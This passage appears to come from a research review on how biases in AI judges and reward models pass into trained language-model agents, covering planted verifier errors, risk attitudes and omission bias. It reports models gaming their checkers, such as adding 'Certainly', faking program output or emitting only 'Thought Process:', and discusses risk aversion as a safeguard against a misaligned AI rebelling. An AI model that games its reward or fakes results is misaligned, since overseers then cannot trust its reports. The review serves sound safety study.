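The first average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and the second is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.565, so training favours the second policy although it succeeds half as often. A developer who tested this judge on an even mix of attempts from the two policies would measure a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 71%. That gives J = 0.56, which would suggest that the judge only slows learning.

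### How far a small bias can move the policy

Developers often keep the trained policy π close to its starting point π₀, for instance to preserve skills that the reward doesn't cover. They do this by subtracting a penalty from the average score, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

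The effect is easiest to see with two behaviours that have average scores S₁ and S₂. If the agent chooses the first with probability p, and did so with probability p₀ before training, the quantity to maximize is

p·S₁ + (1 − p)·S₂ − β·[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp((S₁ − S₂)/β)

So training multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the score difference. For any number of trajectories, the same calculation gives π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp(S(τ)/β), where S(τ) is the average score with the random error removed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) states this result with β as a multiplier instead of a divisor.

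Suppose two behaviours are equally good, but the judge scores one of them 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the favoured behaviour by exp(0.1/0.05) = e² ≈ 7.4. If the agent started with an even split, it ends up choosing that behaviour 88% of the time. With β = 0.1 the share is 73%, and with β = 0.01 it is over 99.99%. The bias can also outweigh a real difference in quality. If the other behaviour is better by 0.05, the favoured one still scores 0.05 higher, and with β = 0.05 its odds grow by a factor of 2.7.

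These figures apply to training that runs until the policy stops changing, but real runs often end earlier. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the effective strength of the penalty. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact odds.

The formula also helps explain why random errors sometimes lower the final accuracy. They reduce the average score difference between a success and a failure from 1 to J. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, training on perfect verdicts multiplies the odds of success by e² ≈ 7.4, but training on verdicts with J = 0.6 multiplies them by only e^1.2 ≈ 3.3, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues predict that errors affect only the speed of training, but their prediction applies to training without this penalty. In one experiment, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi reconcile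 this result with the prediction by pointing out that the experiment used a penalty and a fixed training budget.

Starting odds matter as well. A favoured behaviour that starts at odds of 1 to 100 reaches only 7.4 to 100 in the example above, and one that the policy never tries can't grow. But Itzhak and colleagues found that models built on the same pretrained model share biases, at least when they answer questions. If the developer builds the agent and the judge on the same pretrained model, the agent's starting odds may therefore already favour the behaviour that the judge overrates, and training would multiply them further.

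A habit can also appear during training without a biased judge. According to the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several behaviours are equally good, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over under GRPO without a penalty, even if the judge is perfect. Separating the two causes requires two training runs that differ only in the reward. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses this design for small chat models. It trains each model once with the original reward model and once with a corrected one, keeping the starting point, prompts, penalty and schedule the same. Another model then checks the answers for wordiness, unsupported confidence and flattery.

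### Experiments with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested which errors a model learns to exploit. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and planted one known error at a time in the checker. They could then compare the reward that the model received with the reward that it deserved. In their experiments and Gupta and Joshi's summary of them, the results were:

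| Planted error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% correct |
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
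| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

Wrongly rejecting a format did little lasting damage because the model could stop using that format. Accepting near misses did more harm. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all attempts got the same reward and the model had little left to learn from.

The two keywords show that an inherited habit can include much more than the feature that causes it. With "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to the front of ordinary reasoning. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output. The checker required only the word, but in the model's earlier text "python" came with this whole way of answering, and training reinforced all of it. Similarly, an agent rewarded for a confident closing line might also learn to stop checking its own work, if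 the two usually occur together.

Egashira and colleagues also found that the checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome, since training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers. The damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on its conditional advantage, which is roughly how much better than average an output scores when it contains the trigger. The model didn't exploit a keyword that worked only half of the time, because its advantage was too small. If this carries over to agents, a judge's bias will be less dangerous on tasks where honest work already earns a high score.

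These experiments use a rule-based checker with artificial errors, and each attempt is a short text. They are strong evidence for how training responds to an exploitable error, but they don't show which exploitable errors a real judge has.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that score text against a rubric. The model trained on those scores learned to exploit six of the biases after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. It took longer to exploit biases that were less closely related to the task. A model can also learn to exploit a weakness that nobody planted. In another experiment they describe, the judge tended to accept answers that opened with a generic phrase about reasoning, and after a model was trained on its verdicts, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

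In another experiment, a policy trained on a yes-or-no judge for mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. The same judge and task can produce a harmful habit in one run and not in another, so one run without such a habit is weak evidence that a bias is safe.

Judges can also become less accurate as the policy changes. In a study of judges that work without a reference answer, the true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as stronger models produced the answers. The study didn't involve training, but it suggests that an improving policy could make its failures harder for the judge to spot. Testing the judge on trajectories from before training would not reveal this decline in accuracy.

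### From pretrained model to reward model to trained model

When a developer fits a reward model to a judge's choices, the model can pick up any bias in those choices. It can also inherit bias from the pretrained language model that developers usually build it from.

Christian and colleagues studied the second route. They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every token in the vocabulary by its reward. Among ten leading open reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference.

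To rule out other causes, the team trained its own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilized without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference. But a model trained from a Qwen base still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs between two reward models that other developers had trained with a different method.

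This is good evidence that a base model's leanings persist in a reward model, but the study didn't train any policy on these rewards. It also looked at single words about values, which are very different from a shopping agent's trajectory. A developer who distils a judge's verdicts into a smaller model should still expect the leanings of that model's base to affect the result, and a few thousand verdicts may not be enough to override them.

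In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fitted ordinary reward models to preference labels with a gender bias, and the reward models largely reproduced it. In a separate experiment, they built a reward as a weighted sum of many rubric scores. For each prompt, they selected the candidate answer with the highest reward, then trained a language model to imitate the selected answers. They changed only the weights for liberal and conservative argumentation, and kept the prompts, candidates and training procedure the same.

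All three language models shifted towards the political side that the reward favoured. They also shifted on topics that the researchers had left out of training, so they had learned a general leaning. The researchers biased the reward deliberately, but an accidental bias would act through the same selection of answers. The experiment trained the models to imitate chat answers and did not include sequences of actions or reinforcement learning. It is most relevant to methods that filter training data by score, such as the selection of simulated robot attempts by Guo and colleagues.

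*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of judges that score text against rubrics, states that policies inherit the biases of the judges that trained them, and that combining several judges doesn't remove the biases they share. This is a warning, not a measurement of the trained models' habits.

### How close the evidence comes to agents

Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained an agent to drive a car on a simulated four-lane highway. Each episode ended with a crash or after 40 steps. At each step, the agent received the simulator's own reward plus feedback on its driving. In some runs this feedback came from rules that stood in for a human, and in others from Mistral 7B, a small language model.

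The balanced version of the rules gives +1 for keeping the lane and +2 for a safe path. The aggressive version gives −2 for each of these and +2 for speeding up when a collision is possible. A reckless version rewards abrupt manoeuvres. The agent received the feedback either directly or through a reward model fitted to it:

| Feedback | Average steps driven | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
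| Balanced rules, direct | 40 | 28.5 |
| Aggressive rules, direct | 7 | 5.9 |
| Reckless rules, direct | 3 | 1.8 |
| Balanced rules, reward model | 40 | 27.6 |
| Aggressive rules, reward model | 40 | 29.4 |
| Reckless rules, reward model | 34.4 | 25.4 |
| Mistral 7B, direct | 40 | 28.5 |

With direct feedback, the agent clearly took on the bias. Part of the reason may be the per-step offset described earlier. Under the aggressive rules, a car that keeps its lane on a safe path gets −4 at each step, and the speed bonus is at most +2. Careful driving therefore loses points at every step, and a crash stops the losses. Under the reckless rules, the speed bonus is at most +1, so the losses are larger, and episodes under these rules were the shortest. Nazir and Banerjee didn't test this explanation.

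They conclude that even minor biases in feedback can badly damage a policy, but the biases they tested were large enough to turn rewards for safe driving into penalties. Training was also very short, at 10,000 steps. In a second environment, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the agent trained on reckless feedback did better than the one trained on balanced feedback (−30.0 against −38.2).

In the highway runs, the reward model seems to have protected the agent from most of the bias. Nazir and Banerjee attribute this to the model's ability to generalize. Other reward models may not give the same protection, since those of Gaebler and colleagues largely reproduced the bias in their training labels.

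The results provide even less evidence about biases in language-model judges. Mistral's feedback led to the same average reward as the balanced rules, to three decimal places, on the standard highway and in two harder traffic scenarios. The agents probably learned to drive the same way in both cases, so the comparison can't show how good Mistral's feedback was. The experiment added biases only to the simulated human feedback and didn't test Mistral for any.

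Gupta and Joshi found no study of how errors in verifying agents affect their training. Earlier work trained agents on judges' scores, but not with judges that had a known bias. Yang and colleagues came close to such a study when they trained the same web agent with two different judges and got nearly the same success rate. But similar success rates don't rule out different habits, because an agent can learn to pad its reports or avoid certain actions and still finish as many tasks as one that hasn't.

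## What attitude to risk would the agent inherit?

Two agents can complete the same share of tasks and still handle uncertainty differently. For example, one shopping agent might buy a phone case for $6.99 from a well-known shop, while another might order one for $4.99 from a seller who may never ship it. An agent's risk attitude is how it ranks a gamble against a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average. Training on a judge's scores could give an agent a risk attitude even if the developer never thought about it.

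No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on a judge's scores and then measured its attitude to risk. Researchers have measured how language models choose between gambles and, in one closely related experiment, trained models on rewards with different penalties for mistakes. Any conclusion drawn from these results about an agent trained by a judge is a prediction.

### Expected utility and prospect theory

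*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) introduces risk attitudes with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. They agree about the values and the chances, so they choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ.

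Expected utility theory would send both of them to A, because it ranks actions only by their probability-weighted average value:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

Here u(x) is the value, or utility, of outcome x. A coin flip that wins 10 units of utility or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Under the theory these bets are equally good, but hardly anyone would treat them as equal.

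Expected utility can still describe caution about money. If u flattens as the amount grows, the second $100 adds less utility than the first, so a coin flip for $200 is worth less than a sure $100. But in 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that no utility curve can explain. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, but people tend to refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second.

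Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people actually choose. It treats each outcome x as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as the money a person has now, and gives it the value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

When α is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. This makes people cautious about gains, but it also makes them gamble to avoid a sure loss. When λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than an equal gain, which is loss aversion. The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

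w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) lists the median values that Tversky and Kahneman found in people in 1992: α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, a 10% chance counts as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%. A person with these values would trade an even chance of $100 or nothing for a sure payment of about $37. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent, and for a risk-neutral person it would be $50.

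### How language models choose between gambles

Older models were already less averse to losses than people. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a set of gambles, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo chose consistently enough to analyse. Both were less cautious about gains than people. A year later, *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* found that GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral, but that this changed when it was told to adopt a personality, especially one with higher or lower openness.

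*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested newer models on choices between a sure amount and a coin flip, with gains and losses of up to £12. The fitted loss-aversion coefficient, λ, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models, compared with 2.25 in the classic human estimate and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. Five of the models took the coin flip in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher average payoff and in at most 10% of trials where it had the lower. When the averages were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. A few models followed the averages less closely. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled whatever the amounts, and none of the fitted formulas described its choices well.

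Reasoning seems to bring models closer to neutrality. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen3 reasoning model that had a λ near 1 and treated both amounts and stated probabilities almost linearly. They left models without a reasoning step out of this analysis because those models often failed basic tests of consistent preferences. The Qwen3 model still strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, and a prompt describing a mild state of fear made it refuse every gamble.

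Other experiments found strong human-like patterns. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote scenarios with a sure option, a moderate gamble and a long shot, all with the same average result. In a championship game with two minutes left, five models chose the sure option in 88.8% of answers when the score was tied. When their team was 15 points behind, they chose the long shot in 85.6%. The pattern reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models made safe choices in 87.2% of answers under the loss wording and 41.6% under the gain wording. In a scenario about a business merger, the wording made little difference. When Payne replaced the scenarios with bare mathematics, the pattern disappeared.

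The sports result may not be a bias. A tied team can win with any lead, while a team that is 15 points behind will lose unless something unusual happens. Points therefore have a different value in the two situations, and it can be sensible to gamble when behind but not when tied.

The disagreement between these experiments is also smaller than it looks. All of Payne's options had the same average, so a model could maximize the average and still choose based on the story. Most of Marks and Vollberg's gambles were better or worse on average than the sure amount, and there the models mostly chose based on the numbers. Bini and colleagues found human-like answers to preference questions, but in models from 2024 and earlier.

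A judge could still have a stable attitude of its own. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on steering a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. Each model first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose an action, so the team could distinguish models that missed a danger from models that accepted it. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from cautious to bold across the tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 from the perfect agreement they report, and five models are too few to show that stable attitudes are typical.

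### The curve of the score

If the judge gives outcome x the score f(x), an agent trained to raise its average score will value a gamble at p₁·f(x₁) + p₂·f(x₂) + …. This is the expected utility formula with f in place of u, so the judge's scoring curve becomes the agent's utility function. The agent can become cautious about a gamble even if the judge would take it.

Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 100 and the judge's score is the square root of the outcome. An even chance of 0 or 100 then scores 5 on average, the same as a sure 25. The gamble's average outcome is 50, but the trained agent would give it up for a sure 26. If the score instead rises faster and faster, as with x²/100, the agent becomes risk-seeking and would turn down a sure 70 for the same gamble.

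Marks and Vollberg's experiment gives an idea of how curved a model's ratings can be. They also asked models how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted a power curve to the ratings. For two of the models they varied how much the model could compare. The last column shows what an even chance of 0 or 100 would be worth to an agent if a judge scored outcomes on the same curve:

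| How the model rated outcomes | Exponent α | Equivalent sure outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1 to 3 |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 13 to 29 |
| All in one list | 0.87 to 0.98 | 45 to 49 |

Across the nine models, the exponents for single ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. These curves are so flat that even small gains often got nearly the highest rating. If judges score trajectories in the same way, a judge that scores attempts one at a time would train a very cautious agent, while one that scores them in groups would train a nearly risk-neutral one. But rating how a sum of money would feel is a different task from grading an agent's work, and a judge with a detailed rubric may be less affected.

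A rubric also implies an attitude to risk, even if risk appears nowhere in it. Under the five-level rubric of Lee and colleagues, a sure 3 is worth as much as an even chance of 1 or 5. For the shopping agent, an order that violates a major requirement (a 3) would be as good as an even chance of a perfect order (a 5) or no progress at all (a 1). A user who has to return the wrong phone case might well prefer the gamble.

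When the reward comes from comparisons, the shape of the reward curve depends on how consistently the judge chooses. Suppose it prefers an outcome of 50 to one of 0 in 95% of comparisons, but 100 to 50 in only 75%. If the reward for 0 is set to 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 50 a reward of about 2.9 (the logarithm of 19) and 100 a reward only 1.1 higher. An even chance of 0 or 100 then has an average reward of 2.0, so the agent prefers a sure 50. Yet the judge may value both improvements equally but detect the second less reliably.

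### Losses and probabilities

Loss aversion passes to the agent in the same way, because the judge applies it to each loss as it happens. If values are linear and losses are weighted by λ, an even bet to win 150 or lose 100 has an average score of 0.5 × 150 − λ × 0.5 × 100, or 75 − 50λ. This is −37.5 at the human value of λ = 2.25, so the agent learns to refuse the bet, but +20 at λ = 1.1, so the agent learns to take it. The score changes sign at λ = 1.5, which lies within the range that Marks and Vollberg measured, so two judges from that range could train one agent to take the bet and another to refuse it.

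However, those values of λ come from choices, whereas a judge that scores outcomes one at a time does something closer to rating. In single ratings, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale on average, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. If it scored a trading agent's outcomes this way, a bet with an even chance of winning £6 or losing £12 would get a positive average score, even though the bet loses £3 on average.

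The judge's score also depends on the reference point. A $6.99 phone case is $3.01 under a $10 budget but $2 more than the cheapest case. The judge applies λ only in the second comparison, where the purchase looks like a loss.

Distorted probabilities work differently, because the agent doesn't inherit them if the judge scores only realised outcomes. Suppose a judge has linear values but human-like decision weights, and the agent can choose between a sure 15 and a 10% chance of 100. If a researcher asks the judge which is better, it treats the 10% as 19%, values the gamble at 19 and recommends it. But if the judge scores only realised outcomes, the gamble scores 100 about 10% of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average score is about 10, so training favours the sure 15.

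The judge values a gamble at the sum of w(p)·v(x), while the agent's average score is the sum of p·v(x). The environment produces each outcome at its true frequency, so the judge never needs to estimate p. The weights w(p) therefore don't affect the agent's average score, but any curvature or loss aversion in v still does. A questionnaire that finds distorted probability weights in a model thus provides little information about an agent trained on that model's scores for outcomes.

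This argument holds only if the agent makes enough attempts. If an action causes a disaster 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include a disaster. In the other groups the action looks safe, and the agent can learn to take it before it has encountered a disaster. A training simulator may also produce disasters at the wrong rate. Both problems could look like an inherited taste for risk, though neither comes from the judge.

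### The pass mark

A success detector has a very sharp curve, with the score jumping from 0 to 1 at the pass mark. Suppose it accepts any outcome of at least 60. A sure 50 then scores 0, while a 30% chance of 100 scores 0.3 on average, so training favours the gamble even though its average outcome is only 30. The incentive reverses when the sure outcome passes. A sure 60 scores 1, while a 90% chance of 100 scores 0.9 on average.

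The agent should therefore gamble when it would otherwise fail and play safe when it would otherwise pass, much like the sports team in Payne's scenario. Bias in the judge can change the point at which the agent switches. If a lenient judge also accepts an outcome of 50, the agent in the first example no longer has a reason to gamble.

For the shopping agent, a wrong purchase and no purchase both score 0. If the agent isn't sure it has found the cheapest case, buying that case can only help its score, while stopping to ask the user earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the same problem in question answering, where a reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing. The paper adds a second term to the reward, which penalises confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones.

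Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these predictions. They trained language models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the model should answer only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0 for λ = 0, 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10. The developer chooses λ, but it has the same effect as loss aversion in a judge that counts a correct answer as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 1.

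A small Qwen3 model trained on logic puzzles changed its behaviour as the formula predicts:

| Penalty λ | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost always answers; about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% wrong; declines 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% wrong; declines nearly all hard puzzles |
| 20 | Declines everything |

The runs used the same training data, starting model and nearly all the same settings, so the penalty probably caused the difference. On harder mathematics problems with a larger model, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model declined about a third of the problems. The effect also depended on when training ended. With λ = 10, the model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles, then returned to answering about 90% of them. Stopping the run at step 80 would have produced a model that declined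 far more often than one stopped at step 300.

Telling a model about the penalty after training had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points, and the models still typically declined less than 1% of the questions. Instructing a model to be careful may therefore not undo a tendency to guess that training has rewarded.

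These results are good evidence that the weight the reward gives to losses affects how willing a model is to take chances. They don't show what a judge would do, because a program graded each answer against the known solution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also points out that the λ/(1 + λ) threshold describes an ideal case. A real model may misjudge its chance of being right, and training may not reach the optimum. An agent's uncertainty also builds up over many actions, which none of these experiments included.

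### When the judge sees the gamble

A judge that reads the whole trajectory sees the agent's decision as well as its result, and may lower the score because the agent took a chance. Suppose the agent can have a sure 50 or a 60% chance of 100, and the judge's score is the outcome, minus 15 points if the agent gambled. The gamble's average outcome is 60 but its average score is 45, so the agent learns to take the sure 50, even though the judge scores outcomes linearly and without loss aversion.

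The results on how models choose between gambles apply directly here, and distorted probabilities can matter again. If the judge treats a 10% chance as 19%, it may praise a long shot as a good decision before it looks at the result. Reasoning models handled stated probabilities well, which suggests that a reasoning judge would do little harm when the trajectory includes the odds. But a shopping site doesn't state the chance that an unknown seller will ship. The Qwen3 model's tendency to avoid unknown odds suggests that such a judge might mark down the $4.99 order by more than its risk justifies. The effect of the fear prompt suggests that developers could unintentionally change a judge's attitude to risk by filling its instructions with alarming language about serious mistakes.

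A judge might also criticise the gamble only when it fails. In the example, deducting 30 points for each failed gamble lowers the average score to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48, so the agent still learns to prefer the sure 50. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) defines outcome bias as judging a decision by its result rather than by the information available at the time. It also cites the finding that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. A judge with this bias would treat a detail as a warning sign in a failed attempt and overlook the same detail in a successful one. If the sure option is to do nothing, a judge's preference for inaction would also steer the agent towards it.

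One response is to score only the quality of the decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as having enough information to learn the true probabilities. Training on thousands of attempts at similar tasks comes fairly close to that assumption, because luck averages out. Scoring outcomes is therefore easier to defend in training than when a developer evaluates a single attempt.

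The effect of luck is harder to remove when an agent learns from single runs. *Lessons from Luck* tests agents that write lessons into a memory for later use. In 256 artificial worlds, a scripted earlier run used either the more reliable or the less reliable of two tools, and the experimenters assigned its success or failure. They then checked whether the resulting lesson changed which tool a fresh session of the same model chose. In an exploratory analysis, they found that luck in the earlier run affected later choices through the written lessons in two of the systems tested, without any training on scores.

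A risk-neutral judge doesn't guarantee a risk-neutral agent either. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* shows that a rational agent can become risk-seeking or risk-averse if its task ends when it runs out of resources. For example, a web agent with three steps left may buy the first phone case it finds because it has no time to compare others.

### Training a chosen attitude

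Some researchers want to choose an agent's risk attitude deliberately. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill argue that developers should try to make AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. If a system turned out to have harmful goals, it would then prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, which has the utility function

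u(x) = −e^(−ax)

The constant a sets how cautious the agent is. At a = 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. The curve soon becomes almost flat, so enormous prizes add very little utility. The agent also makes the same choice however much money it already has, so a trainer can reward the right choice without knowing the agent's other resources.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make cautious choices at low stakes, then tested it at astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option 2.45% of the time. Training on worked examples raised the rate to about 65%, or 67% in a variant that included exact ties. The rate was 46% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. These are large changes, but a safeguard that fails about a third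 of the time is weak. The team also tuned a reward model that reliably scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning. A developer could use such a model to deliberately raise or lower the scores given to gambles.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition without worked answers. They wrote a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the utility function above. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student model, without the constitution, answered open-ended decision problems, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the training problems used the format of the final test, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities.

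On the test menus, the two Gemma students came close to their teachers, while the two Qwen students improved much less. The ranking changed when the format did, such as when the decision was hidden in a larger task or words like "likely" replaced numbers. The best student for each Qwen model then made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples or answer pairs. On Gemma, those other methods did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favours character training because it uses the best of twelve constitutions.

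One side effect of training was that all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Another was that the larger Gemma student was too cautious on every problem that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The Gemma models' caution also carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, and more weakly to decisions about lives saved and money for another user. The effect on another user's money matters because Thornley and MacAskill's proposal concerns the agent's own resources. A user who wants a bold investment plan would not be well served by an agent that is equally cautious with the user's money.

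### Whose attitude should the agent have?

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two answers. An agent can be a proxy that copies its user's risk attitude, as a personal assistant might, or an off-the-shelf tool whose risk attitude the developer sets or limits to get good results. In the restaurant example, a proxy would try restaurant A for Nate and book restaurant B for Kate, while a tool might book the same restaurant for both. A proxy respects what each user wants, but one acting for a reckless user can harm others and leave the developer partly responsible.

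A proxy also needs accurate information about what its user wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices between hypothetical gambles don't predict their real choices, and that people give inconsistent answers when asked in different ways. Language models add further errors. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models made reasonable decisions on behalf of a person described to them in simple situations but did worse in complex ones.

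An agent trained on one judge with one scoring curve will, by default, have the same attitude to risk for every user. A developer could put the user's risk tolerance in the prompt and train the agent to respond to it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried a version of this, training a single model with a penalty that changed from prompt to prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match models they had trained separately for each penalty.

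The developer's interests can also differ from the user's. A company whose agent makes a million purchases sees mostly the average result, so it may be happy with an agent that maximizes it. Each user sees only a few purchases and bears the loss when the $4.99 case never arrives. Maximizing the average score favours the company's interests unless the score penalizes failed orders heavily enough.

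## Do judges punish harmful action more than harmful inaction?

An agent can harm its user by doing something or by letting something happen. Suppose the online shop offers a $3 warranty with every phone case, and the user doesn't want one. The agent might tick an empty warranty box at checkout, or it might leave the box ticked when the shop has already ticked it. Either way, the user loses $3. A judge with an omission bias treats harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, so it would take more points off when the agent ticked the box itself. An agent trained on that judge's scores could learn to leave things as it finds them.

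### Omission bias in people

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people scenarios with two options, an action and an omission, that had the same intentions, motives and consequences. In one scenario, a tennis player believes he can beat his opponent only if the opponent is ill, and he either makes the opponent ill or lets him become ill. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or as a less bad decision, than the harmful action. These ratings were associated with the view that an omission doesn't cause the outcome.

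Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated one of these experiments with 313 people and compared groups that had read different versions. People who read about harmful action rated it 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than others rated harmful inaction, a moderate effect. This design resembles having a judge score each attempt on its own.

Comparing options side by side may weaken the bias. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two choices together, the total harm influenced their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. If the same is true of language models, a judge that compares two attempts would have less omission bias than one that scores them separately. But participants in the 1991 experiments also read about pairs of options, and many still rated the omission more leniently.

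Uncertainty seems to strengthen the preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990) found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous. Agents often face ambiguous risks, such as the chance that an unknown seller will never ship a $4.99 phone case.

People also seem to adapt to being judged less harshly for harmful inaction. *The Omission Strategy* describes two experiments in which one player could take another's money either by acting or by doing nothing. The experimenters varied whether a third player could punish the taker, to test whether people choose omissions because others condemn them less. An agent trained by a judge with this bias would have the same incentive to choose harmful omissions over harmful actions.

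### Separating inaction from its outcome

Many well-known dilemmas can't reveal an omission bias. Baron and Goodwin (2020) note in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that the option with the better consequences in a standard dilemma usually involves acting, while the option that follows a moral rule involves doing nothing. So a person who does nothing may care about the rule or may simply prefer not to act.

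The same problem affects tests of language models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two models by asking each 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley. OpenAI's o1-mini answered "yes" in 99.2% of runs and GPT-4o in 41.5%. The o1-mini model may give more weight to the number of lives saved, or it may be more willing to intervene whatever the result.

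Two mirrored versions of the same scenario can separate these explanations. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering. A friend in the car knows how to euthanize it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the omission frame, the friend will euthanize the deer unless the driver intervenes.

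| Answer | Action frame: "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" | Omission frame: "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (act) | The deer dies quickly | The deer continues to suffer |
| No (do nothing) | The deer continues to suffer | The deer dies quickly |

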